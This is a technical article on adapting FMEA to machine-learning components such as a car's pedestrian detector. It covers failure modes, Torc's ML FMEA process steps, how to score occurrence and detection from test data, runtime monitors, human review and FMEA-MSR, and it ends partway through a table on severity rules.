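Burton also offers a way to say which outputs count as failures without specifying the right answer for every image. Engineers write a contract with two parts, assumptions about the operating conditions and guarantees about the output:

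for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

M(i) is the system's output for input i, and it must satisfy the guarantees G whenever the assumptions A hold. For the pedestrian detector, the guarantee is that the system correctly detects each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, often enough and with a small enough position error to avoid collisions. Under this guarantee, a miss in a single image may be a model error without being a system failure. Engineers have to supply the numbers, and Burton notes that they must also define what counts as a pedestrian.

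### The failure modes of a pedestrian detector

Czarnecki's slides contain a sample requirement that a team can use to define failures. The system must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with at most half a second of delay for perception and reaction, at most a one-in-a-billion probability of missing them, and a position error of at most half a metre. Missed, late and misplaced detections violate these limits, so they are failure modes. The requirement sets no limits on false detections, detections that come and go, or confidence scores, so the team has to add those.

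The table applies this to an automated car whose planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, acts on the detector's output.

| Failure mode | Output | Possible effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No detection of a pedestrian within range | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian |
| Late | First detection after the permitted delay | The car brakes but cannot stop in time |
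| False | A detection where there is no pedestrian | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind runs into it |
| Misplaced | Position wrong by more than the tolerance | The planner treats a person in the lane as a person on the pavement, and the car does not slow down |
| Unstable between frames | The detection of one person repeatedly disappears and returns | The planner cannot predict the person's path, and the car brakes late or in bursts |
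| Wrongly confident | A confidence score that does not match the chance of being right | A filter discards a real pedestrian with too low a score, or the car brakes for a false detection with too high a score |

The list is not exhaustive, since the detector could also mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist and lead the planner to expect the wrong movement. Its entries also partly overlap. In any single frame, a late or unstable detection looks like a miss. The analyst can tell them apart only by looking at a sequence of frames, which is why Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, build their model of failures around sequences of errors and classify these into patterns. The sequence matters for safety because, as Burton notes, post-processing can often filter out scattered errors but has more trouble with consecutive ones.

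Wrong confidence scores can't be identified from a single frame. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct, and checking this takes many detections. A wrong score can cause harm only if the rest of the software uses it, and the effect depends on how it is used.

A control for one failure mode can create another. Suppose engineers require a detection to persist for five frames before the planner acts on it. Brief false detections no longer cause braking, but the car now responds later to every real pedestrian, and may never respond to one whose detection is unstable. The team has to review the other rows of the FMEA after adding the filter.

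### Why severity does not belong to the error alone

The effects in the table are possible ones. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that a missed or false vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while the same error far away may be harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which traces perception errors to vehicle failures, treats a perception error as relevant to safety only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A false alarm in the next lane, outside the car's path, may not change that decision. The model separates errors that overstate the risk, which can cause needless emergency manoeuvres, from errors that understate it, which can leave the car braking too little. It then relates collision speed to the four ISO 26262 severity classes, which run from no injuries to fatal events.

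An error that is larger by the usual measures of accuracy is not necessarily more severe. Placing a distant pedestrian three metres too far to the left may not matter, while a one-metre error near the kerb may decide whether the car brakes. Severity also depends on the rest of the system. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the result may be no worse than hard braking when radar can stop the car independently, but it can be fatal when the camera is the only sensor.

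Salay and colleagues (2021) address this by pairing errors with situations. Each pair, which they call a hazardous misperception pattern, consists of a driving scenario in which some wrong behaviour by the car would cause a crash, and the sequences of perception errors that would produce that behaviour. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left at a junction while an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop. If the detector misses that vehicle over several frames, the car may begin the turn. Analysis and experiment can establish which sequences of misses are enough to cause this. One pattern might be missing the vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. Their basic version treats all crashes as equally severe, so it identifies dangerous errors but does not rank them by severity.

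Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives no detailed guidance on evaluating severity. Their method works backwards from hazardous vehicle behaviour to the sequences of errors in each module that could cause it.

An FMEA team has to decide how much of the situation to write into each row. All six failure modes in the table could contribute to a death, even a false detection, if the vehicle behind is a heavy lorry. If the team records only the worst effect of each, all six will have the same severity, and severity will no longer help to rank them. Splitting each failure mode by situation restores the differences, but six failure modes in ten situations make 60 rows for one component. The team can reduce that number by pairing errors only with scenarios in which the vehicle-level analysis has found a possible crash, but it will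 then miss any dangerous scenario that the earlier analysis overlooked.

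## How is the analysis applied to the training and upkeep of a model?

A worksheet for a pedestrian detector may list "too few night images" as the cause of a missed pedestrian without showing why there were too few. Perhaps nobody asked for them, the collection teams drove only by day, or a cleaning script removed dark frames as faulty. These are failures in the process of building the model, and car makers already analyse failures of that kind with process FMEA.

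In 2025 engineers from Torc and from TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, adapted the process FMEA to machine learning (ML) and called the result the ML FMEA. They saw a need because standards such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 call for analysis of the development process but hardly explain how to do it. Torc treats the model as the output of a process, but a team also needs to analyse the model's own outputs. Paul Schmitt, the first author, said in Torc's 2025 webinar *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* that a quality process will give a quality model. That claim is too strong, because a well-run project can train a detector on a poor definition of "pedestrian".

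### The eleven steps

Torc divides development into eleven steps and lists several possible failures for each, along with remedies that ML engineers already know. The table gives one failure per step.

| Step | What happens | Possible failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team defines the problem and asks for data | The requests are incomplete | A clearer definition of the problem |
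| 2. Collect data | Other teams gather the data | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Limits on season, place and time of day |
| 3. Ingest data | Data from many sources go into one store | Camera and radar recordings are out of step | Time stamps and cross-checks between sensors |
| 4. Validate data | The team checks the data's quality | Anomalies slip through | Automated checks for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
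| 5. Preprocess data | Software cleans and rescales the data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The team picks an algorithm and fits the model | The model fits its training examples too closely | Repeated tests on different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The team adjusts the training settings | The settings are poor | A systematic search for better ones |
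| 8. Analyse model | The team studies its performance | The team relies on a single measure | Several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | The model moves to the processor it will run on | The processor has too little memory or speed | An automated check before release |
| 10. Validate model | The team tests the model on unseen data | The test data derive from the training data | Independently collected test data |
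| 11. Analyse model feedback | The team follows the model in use | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitoring for drift, a change in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer |

The list puts deployment before validation, which looks odd, and the paper makes the order more confusing by describing deployment as the point where the model starts working on live data. Schmitt's explanation in the webinar makes more sense. Moving a model from the cloud to a vehicle's smaller processor means reshaping it, so the team has a new model that it must validate before it goes into the field. A team that borrows the list should read step 9 as Schmitt does, or it will release the model before testing it.

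This list is one of many possible. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), which draws lessons from an ML project in the public sector, notes that ML still has no universally accepted engineering process, and Schmitt expects pipelines to differ between industries and even between companies. The choice of list matters because a missing step gets no rows. The 2025 list has no separate step for labelling, which means marking the right answers in the training data. Yet Krzysztof Pennar, Schmitt's co-author, used labelling in the webinar to show why the method is useful. A team that traces a failure to its training data may decide to collect more images, when the images were fine and the labels had a systematic error.

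### One row, from preprocessing to control

Most of the worksheet is the same as in an ordinary process FMEA. Torc keeps the columns for guide words, the effect on the higher-level system or customer, S, O, D, the RPN, recommended actions and the person responsible. Guide words are prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", which a team applies to a step to think of ways it could go wrong. Four columns change, and the template comes with their entries already filled in. One row for the preprocessing step looks like this:

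| Column | Ordinary equivalent | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ML pipeline step | Process step or function | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Same | Missing |
| Failure mode of the ML model of interest | Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Potential ML pipeline cause | Cause | Poor handling of missing values |
| Current best practice or process control | Current controls | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
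| Effect, scores, actions, owner | Same | For the team to fill in |

(The paper itself matches the cause column to the ordinary "effects" column. This is probably a slip, since the entries are causes and Schmitt calls it the cause column in the webinar.)

For example, suppose that each training frame for a pedestrian detector combines a camera image with a distance reading, and that heavy rain often causes the distance reading to be missing. The preprocessing script deletes every frame with a missing value, which removes most of the frames recorded in heavy rain. The detector therefore learns little about people in the rain and later misses someone crossing the road in wet weather.

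The control in the row would help if different engineers were cleaning the data in different ways, but not if the standard procedure itself deleted incomplete frames, because the script would then make the same mistake every time. A more useful control would compare the mix of weather before and after cleaning. The template's next two rows have a similar weakness. The control for incorrect scaling of the data is automated feature engineering, in which software creates and evaluates new input variables, but that does not check whether the scaling was right. The control for inadequate feature engineering is to document the transformations, which helps someone find the error later but does not prevent it.

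The failure-mode column is also imprecise. "Insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of the step, whereas a failure mode of the model would be a missed pedestrian. All three guide words lead to this entry, even "incorrect", although data can be preprocessed extensively and still come out wrong. The template is therefore more useful as a checklist of causes than as a list of failure modes, and a team would benefit from adding the output failure that each cause could produce.

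### What the evidence supports so far

The 2025 version keeps S, O, D and the RPN unchanged, so it has the same faults, and the rain row could rank below a minor delay in importing data. In the webinar, the presenters still recommended comparing defects by their RPNs to see which were riskier.

The 2025 paper left it to future work to demonstrate any benefit. By the time of the webinar, Torc had spent several months trying the method on one of its own models and was forming a group of organisations to compare results. It had also put the template on the code-sharing site GitHub for others to use and amend.

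*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds two steps to the analysis. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The other step covers the construction of ground truth (the answers that count as right) or reward signals (the scores that guide a model learning by trial and error), which closes the gap over labelling. The paper also replaces the general scoring criteria, which had proved ambiguous, with criteria written for ML. Clearer criteria should help two teams give the same row the same scores, but multiplying those scores would still be a mistake.

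Schmitt and colleagues now call the method "proven", but their paper shares authors with the original, and no independent team seems to have published an evaluation. A study could settle the matter by counting the serious faults found before release by teams using the template and by teams using their normal reviews.

Outside evidence concerns only the general idea of applying FMEA to ML. Kroll, Moon, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of ML. They also asked for the practitioners' first reactions to FMEA and to STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control of a system instead of failed parts. The researchers concluded that the two methods could give assessments of these risks a suitable structure. First reactions are weak evidence, and the interviews took place before the ML FMEA existed.

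### How severe is a failure that harms nobody until later?

A fault in the preprocessing step can cause harm only later, on the road, through the deployed model. Faults in a factory process also cause harm later, through the product, but their effects are easier to measure. For example, a wrong welding current makes a weak weld, and engineers can pull sample welds apart to find out how weak. The effect of a fault in training data depends on the rest of the data, and sometimes there is no effect.

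One option is to rate a process failure's severity by the worst effect it could have on the whole system, which is ordinary FMEA practice. PTC's *The FMEA Process*, a guide from an engineering-software company, bases severity on the worst-case effects on the item, the system and the mission. The ML FMEA has a column for the effect on the higher-level system, and Schmitt said in the webinar that severity numbers "cascade down" from the system's own FMEA. With this option, the rain row gets a severity of 10.

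Nearly every other row also scores 10 for severity, because late data, bad labels, poor settings and a test set that is too easy can all end in a missed pedestrian. Severity therefore no longer helps to rank the rows, and a rule that sends every 10 to review would send nearly the whole worksheet.

The alternative is to score the effect on the model, such as the rise in its error rate. This separates the rows, and engineers can measure it by deliberately putting the fault into a copy of the data, retraining, and comparing the two models. But a dangerous failure may barely change the average. Suppose the detector normally misses 2% of pedestrians in all weathers, and 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in rain. If the cleaning error makes the detector miss 20% of those, its overall miss rate rises only from 2% to 2.36%. That would earn a low severity score, though the detector is now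 ten times as likely to miss a person in the rain. If the same script also cleaned the test set, it would have removed most of the rain frames there too, and the measured rise would be even smaller. A 10 on this scale would also no longer mean death or serious injury, so a severity override written for the system's worksheet would not work on this one.

Inheriting severity is the safer choice, provided the team traces each process failure to its effects on the model's output. The team should list the output failures that could follow and the situations in which they matter, and take the severity from those rows of the model's own FMEA. A fault that can cause only brief false detections in slow traffic then need not be rated 10. If nobody knows which output failures could follow, the team has to use the severity of the worst one.

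The measured change in the model is still useful, but it should count toward likelihood. It resembles β, which in the military criticality formula is the chance that a failure mode leads to the loss. The ML FMEA has no column for this, and a team that wanted to separate the many failure modes rated 10 could add one.

All this first requires an analysis of the whole system, which the 2025 steps did not include. A panelist at Torc's webinar said that, as a safety assessor, he would not be happy with an ML FMEA done without a hazard and risk analysis. Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland added that the FMEA cannot determine how rigorous a team's controls must be. He would start from the failure rate permitted for the system and calculate how accurate the training images must be. That calculation is difficult because the team can convert the number of wrong labels into failures per hour only if it knows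 how the model responds to them.

### Failures of the project

A project can also fail before there is a model to analyse. Naoshi Uchihira's *Project FMEA for Recognizing Difficulties in Machine Learning Application System Development* (2022) applies the method to the difficulties of running an ML project. *From Pre-labeling to Production* mentions several that could go in such a worksheet: the effort needed to develop an ML component is hard to estimate, requirements are a bottleneck, and deployment depends on cooperation between data scientists and software engineers. The effects are mostly delay, cost and a product that nobody wants, so a severity of 10 might mean a cancelled project, and those scores should stay out of the safety worksheet. The causes are still worth including there, because a team that has underestimated the work may cut testing to save time.

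### When to reopen the analysis

A factory process may run unchanged for years, but engineers expect to retrain a model. Torc lists delayed updates as a separate failure and recommends regular retraining. A team that retrains every month cannot redo the whole FMEA each time, so it has to decide beforehand which rows to review after each kind of change.

*Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (2025) describes SPIRA, a system that detects respiratory insufficiency and keeps logs of its use. A second program summarises the logs to help the team decide whether to retrain the model, redesign it, or update another component. Any of these decisions could also trigger a review of the worksheet, though they do not all need the same review.

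When a team retrains a model using the same process, the list of process failures stays mostly the same. But the evidence behind the scores is out of date, so the team should repeat the tests in each important condition, including the rare ones, and rescore the rows that relied on those tests.

A new data source prompts another review of the rows for collecting, importing, validating and preprocessing data. Such a change can be easy to overlook. Torc points out that sensor makers update their firmware, the software built into the device, while a vehicle is still in development, so the same sensor may begin to deliver different data. New labelling rules or a new labelling contractor should prompt the same review.

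A change in operating conditions requires a deeper review because it can alter severity. A detector that moves from motorways to city streets will encounter far more pedestrians, so the team has to return to the system-level analysis before revising the process worksheet. The team also has to do this when the car changes but the model does not, for instance if a manufacturer removes the radar that backed up the camera.

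A failure in the field should reopen the analysis too. Torc advises teams to review the template for a step they did not address well enough, and to update it with what they learn. One of Torc's remedies for a bad release is to return to an earlier version of the software. This also needs a check, because conditions may have changed since that version passed its tests.

Reopening only the rows for the step that changed can miss faults that cross from one step to another. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that problems in data validation, training and deployment depend on one another. Suppose the team corrects its cleaning script for training but leaves the old one running in the car. The detector then receives inputs prepared differently from its training data, although each step looks sound when its row is reviewed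 alone. SAE International's *SAE1025 Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) recommends clear links between failures across a product's life cycle, which the team could use to find the other rows to check.

None of this works for a model that keeps learning while in use, because there is never a distinct new version to review. Torc advises switching such learning off and accepting extra rounds of deployment and testing. That may reduce accuracy. The same literature review reports that incremental learning, which updates a model bit by bit as data arrive, is more accurate when conditions fluctuate a lot, while retraining suits stable conditions. A team can recover part of the benefit by making the small updates offline and testing each one before release, but it will have to reopen the worksheet more often.

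## Can occurrence and detection be scored for a learned component?

Rescoring a row after retraining makes sense only if the team can say how often the model fails and how often its failures go unnoticed. A team can estimate both rates for a learned component under stated operating conditions. But it can seldom justify a very low occurrence score, and its detection scores often depend on untested assumptions about monitors and people.

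### A test-set error rate is not a failure rate in use

Even for ordinary parts, teams may have little evidence for O. A Quality Digest article on the 2019 automotive handbook notes that a team can estimate O from a study of how consistently a factory process stays within its limits, but may have to guess without one. According to *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008), engineers who have no field data for a new part and score it by "feel" often get inconsistent results, even within one project. A team faces the same problem each time it retrains a model.

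The error rate on a test set is a possible substitute, but it holds only for the test's mix of conditions because errors cluster in some of them. Suppose a maker tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 encounters, each with one pedestrian, and then sells the system to a delivery firm that works mostly at night. The test's error rate may not hold for that firm if the test had a different share of night encounters.

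| Conditions | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Share of the firm's encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Dusk | 900 | 9 | 1% | 20% |
| Night | 100 | 10 | 10% | 60% |

In the test, the detector misses 28 pedestrians in 10,000, or 0.28%. On the firm's routes it would miss 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or about 6.2%. Johnson's *FMECA* reproduces an older automotive scale that ties each O score to a rate. If the team takes the worse score whenever a rate falls between two rates on the scale, the same model gets an O of 6 in the test and 8 on the firm's routes.

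Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the conditions of use into the definition of a classifier's failure rate:

λ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely x is to be the next input. λ is the chance that the classifier gets an input drawn from this profile wrong, so it depends on the profile as well as the classifier.

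I(x) is fixed once training ends, which is another difference from hardware. Wheel-speed sensors in different cars fail at different times, but if a detector fails to detect pedestrians at one badly lit crossing, every car with that detector has the same problem there until someone changes the model.

An FMEA also needs a separate rate for each failure mode, such as labelling a red traffic light green. Splitting the errors by mode leaves fewer to count in each, so each estimate is less certain.

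### How many clean trials a low score needs

Suppose a component gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

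The table applies this bound to the older automotive scale and to the scale that Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM TG-100) wrote for radiotherapy. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* uses the TG-100 scale for a clinic where a model helps to read scans.

| O | Older automotive scale | Clean trials needed | TG-100 scale | Clean trials needed |
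|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 | 4,500,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 450,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,000 | 45,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 240 | 0.5% | 600 |

The failure rate for an O of 1 differs by a factor of 150 between the radiotherapy and automotive scales. After 30,000 trials without a failure, a team could claim an O of 1 on the radiotherapy scale but no better than a 4 on the automotive one. The scores also differ for frequent failures. A component that fails 6% of the time gets a 10 on the radiotherapy scale, where 10 means more than 5%, but an 8 on the automotive scale, where 10 means one in two. O scores from different worksheets are therefore comparable only if the worksheets use the same scale.

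One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team that sees one needs about 7.1 million trials to justify an automotive O of 1. If the team then corrects the model, it can't validly keep the old count, because those trials tested the earlier version.

The trials must also resemble normal use. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that looks for errors from testing that estimates reliability. Images chosen to make the detector fail are good for finding failure modes, but the error rate on them is little help in estimating O.

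### When the trials are not independent

The 3/n bound requires that the result of one trial gives no information about the next, and Dong and colleagues make the same assumption in their definition of λ. Video violates it. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 4.5 million frames in under 42 hours, but a detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will probably find the same person in the next.

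Suppose the 4.5 million frames come from 15,000 encounters of ten seconds each. If the results within an encounter always agree, the test amounts to 15,000 trials, and the bound is one missed pedestrian in 5,000. If they agree only partly, an approximate correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same encounter. With k = 300 and ρ = 0.1, the 4.5 million frames are equivalent to about 146,000 independent trials. The team cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. It has to estimate ρ from the errors of an earlier version, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count each encounter as one trial.

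Encounters can also depend on one another. Those from one city in one dry month share the same streets, weather and clothing. A team that reuses the same test set after every change gradually fits the model to that set, so each clean result is weaker evidence than the last. If the test contains no snow, the bound does not apply to snow, however many trials there were.

### Failures that give no signal

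A broken sensor can often be detected because it sends no signal or an impossible value. A wrong output from a learned component usually looks like a correct one, arriving on time, in the right format, and sometimes with a high confidence score.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* demonstrates this with a model that outlines the liver in CT scans. The model achieved a Dice coefficient of 0.857 on its test set, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. A small, computed change to one scan, which a person would hardly notice, clearly spoiled the outline. Such a change is unlikely to arise by chance, so the experiment does not give a failure rate, but it shows that neither a good test result nor a normal-looking scan guarantees a correct output. When a model's robustness is unknown, the paper starts with a detection score of D = 10,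 before counting any checks already in place.

On the TG-100 scale, the detection score (D) is 10 whenever more than 20% of failures go unnoticed. A new monitor that catches three-quarters of a detector's misses may prevent many accidents, but D stays at 10 because a quarter of the misses still go unnoticed.

Other scales grade the kind of check instead of its success rate. A scale from Accendo Reliability (2018) for failures in service gives a 10 if nothing can detect the failure, a 6 or 7 if planned periodic offline tests may find it, and a 4 or 5 if planned online testing or monitoring may find it. This works for a part that wears out, because an inspection can find the wear before the part breaks. It works less well for a missed pedestrian, because a monthly test may show that the detector has become worse at night but cannot catch an individual miss when it happens. A team should score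 D for catching the individual miss in time, and record the monthly test as a way to update O.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the component while it operates and can trigger a safe response. One kind, an out-of-distribution detector, flags inputs unlike the training data. It may flag a snowy scene if the training data contained little snow, but it offers little protection when the model misinterprets a scene that resembles the training data.

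The rarity of unfamiliar inputs also makes the monitor's alarms hard to act on. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 1% of the ordinary ones. Then about 11 in every 12 alarms are false. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

To score D, the team needs the share of the *model's failures* that the monitor misses, which can be far higher than the monitor's average miss rate. Suppose a detector and a second camera-based model each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that 5% of encounters happen in fog. Each misses about 1.1% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimate that both miss the same person about once in 8,300 encounters.

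Both models actually miss the same person about once in 500 times. Nearly all of these misses happen in fog, where both models miss the same person 4% of the time. The second model therefore fails to catch 18% of the detector's misses, which makes D 9 on the TG-100 scale, not the 5 that the 1.1% average would suggest. This happens even though the example assumes that the two models' errors are independent within each kind of weather.

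Different models may share weaknesses. An input altered to fool one model also works reasonably well on others, as *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* points out, so a second network trained on similar data is a weak check. Radar is usually a better one because fog and darkness affect it less than they affect a camera. The team should test any monitor on the detector's known misses, separately for each important condition.

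Radiotherapy checks also differ in which failures they cover, even without AI. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* compares three ways of checking proton therapy plans against 44 failure modes. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the overall risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and an independent recalculation of the dose by 8.5%. Yet the report calls the recalculation essential for failures that involve images, models and calculations. It also warns against relying mainly on log files unless the clinic validates the logs and the data transfers behind them. The percentages come from expert scores, so they do not measure how many errors each check would catch. But they illustrate why a check that greatly reduces the overall score can still be the wrong one for a particular failure mode.

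### Human reviewers

In the clinical example, a physician reviews the model's output before anyone treats the patient, so a wrong output causes harm only if the physician misses the error. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* proposes lowering the detection score (D) for this reason. Its worksheet, which it describes as generic and not a reference for real clinics, gives D = 2 where a faulty AI output could mislead the physician.

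On the TG-100 scale, a detection score (D) of 2 means that about 0.2% of failures go unnoticed, so physicians would have to catch 499 of every 500 faulty outputs. A clinic could test this by planting known errors among real outputs, with safeguards to keep them from reaching treatment. By the 3/n rule, physicians would have to catch 1,500 planted errors without a miss to support a D of 2. To support a D of 6, which means that 5% go unnoticed, they would have to catch 60 without a miss.

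The 2019 automotive handbook gives much less credit for vigilance. Quality Digest reports that human inspection of a manufacturing process cannot receive a detection (D) rating better than 6. The handbook uses a different scale, and inspecting parts differs from reading scans, but its limit is a sensible starting point for any row that depends on a person's attention.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) cites work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and others that documents automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output, in aviation, medicine and process control. People have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. If one output in 2,000 is faulty and a physician reviews 20 a day, a faulty one comes up about once every 100 working days. Improving the model therefore lowers O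 but may raise D by weakening the review. Physicians could record their own reading before seeing the output, which would keep the two judgements more independent but use some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

D also leaves out whether the reviewer can stop an error in time. Srivastava and Sah include this by separating the chance of failure from the chance that a failure leads to harm:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

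F is a failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the size of the loss. The middle term, the probability that a failure causes harm, covers both detection and response. The paper's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The paper calculates that stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, 83% below the actual loss, assuming that 15% of failures would still have caused harm. It would be a mistake to copy that 15% into a worksheet, because the paper leaves measuring the term from real incidents to future research.

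### FMEA for monitoring and system response

Car engineers use a version of FMEA called FMEA-MSR, short for monitoring and system response, for faults that arise while a customer is using the vehicle. The 2019 AIAG-VDA handbook added it as a supplement to design FMEA (Quality Training Portal, *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*). SAE International then included its own version in the American standard, *J1739* (2021), and VDA (2025) lists FMEA-MSR as a separate method in its guide to choosing a risk analysis.

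FMEA-MSR replaces O and D, and it can also change S. The definitions below follow ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)*.

| Design FMEA | FMEA-MSR | What the new rating describes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Severity after the response | The effect that remains once the system has responded |
| Occurrence (O) | Frequency (F) | How often the cause of the failure arises in use |
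| Detection (D) | Monitoring (M) | How likely the cause is to escape detection in use |

In their corrections to the handbook, AIAG & VDA (2020) give the worst monitoring rating, M = 10, if there is no monitoring or if monitoring and response take longer than the fault-tolerant time interval. That interval is the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

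A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, a monitor has about 1.9 seconds to notice and start full braking. At 20 metres it has less than half a second. A radar comparison that takes one second can prevent a collision at the longer distance but not at the shorter one, where M is 10. M, like severity, therefore depends on the situation, and a single rating for the monitor would hide this difference.

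FMEA-MSR suits runtime monitors better than the ordinary D score does, because it covers what happens in use and whether the response comes soon enough. Its method for establishing how well a monitor works is harder to apply to a learned component. For this, the handbook refers engineers to an annex in the hardware part of ISO 26262. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering Control* similarly relies on diagnostic coverage, which depends on how many of the potential faults the safety mechanisms cover. This works for a circuit because engineers can list its likely faults and check each against a self-test. But nobody can list every scene that will defeat a pedestrian detector, so the team has to estimate coverage from a sample of its misses, which has the same problems as the sample used to estimate O.

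The wording of M refers to detecting the cause of a failure, but nothing in a moving car can detect that the training set had too few night images. A monitor can detect darkness, an unfamiliar input or a disagreement with radar, and the row for a learned component should state which of these the monitor observes.

A lower severity rating is justified only if the response is safe and the monitor works. Slowing down in heavy rain may be safe, but stopping suddenly on a motorway is not. The team should keep the original severity for cases where the monitor misses the failure.

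### Ranges, field data and rescoring

Weighting miss rates by operating conditions, as in the delivery firm's case, removes one large error but leaves others. The night rate counts for 60% of the estimate but comes from only 100 encounters. With 10 misses in those encounters, the 95% interval for the night rate is about 5% to 18%, so the firm's overall miss rate could be about 3% to 11%, which corresponds to an O of 7 or 8. Another 1,000 encounters at night would narrow that range far more than another 10,000 by day.

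Dong and colleagues suggest a way to get more information from each test image. They estimate how often the classifier still gives the right answer when the image changes slightly, then weight the result by how often images of that kind occur in use (the operational profile). The right answer stays the same after these changes because, in the image datasets they cite, images with different true labels differ by much more. They count only correct answers because a classifier that gives every image the same label is stable but useless. The method still needs a good estimate of the operational profile, and testing small pixel changes to a daylight image reveals little about how the classifier performs on the same street at night.

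Writing a range in the worksheet keeps the uncertainty visible. If S = 10, O lies between 2 and 4 and D lies between 3 and 6, the RPN lies between 60 and 240. With a threshold of 100, the team cannot tell from the evidence whether it has to act, which is one argument for letting severity decide. However, a range based on test counts covers only sampling error, not conditions missing from the test or wrong estimates of how often each condition occurs.

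Field data show which conditions the system encounters, but silent failures leave no record. A car can log its own hard braking but not a pedestrian that none of its sensors detected. Two separate checks on the same drives can help estimate the number of hidden misses, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a comparison with radar finds 40 misses, people reviewing the video find 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100, so about 30 misses appear on neither list. If both checks tend to overlook the same pedestrians, the true total is higher.

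Drift makes scores out of date, and the remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mix of conditions changes, as when nights lengthen in winter, the team can reweight the old miss rates. If the model has become less accurate within a condition, perhaps because a new kind of scooter has appeared, the team needs newly labelled data. It should also rescore D, since the same change may have made the monitor less reliable.

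*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* recommends that clinics run their own tests of the model, independent of the vendor, both regularly and after software updates. The test set could include corrupted, random and deliberately misleading inputs. A fixed set is good for detecting changes in the model but cannot detect changes in the patients or scanners, so a clinic also needs a fresh sample of recent cases.

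That sample has to be large. Suppose drift doubles a detector's miss rate from 1% to 2%, and the team labels 300 encounters a month. The team should expect three misses a month before the drift and six after, but even without drift it would see six or more about one month in twelve. With 3,000 encounters a month, it should expect 30 misses before and 60 after, and it would almost never see 60 without drift.

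## Which rules put severity ahead of the ranking?

Organisations that do not want the RPN to determine how they handle their worst failures add a rule about severity. Some review every failure above a set severity score. Others sort the worksheet by severity, or replace the RPN with a table or matrix that gives severity more weight. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same failure.

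Five illustrative rows for a car's automatic braking system show where they differ.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses a pedestrian | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 |
| The system detects a pedestrian late in rain | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The car brakes when nothing is there | 7 | 6 | 4 | 168 |
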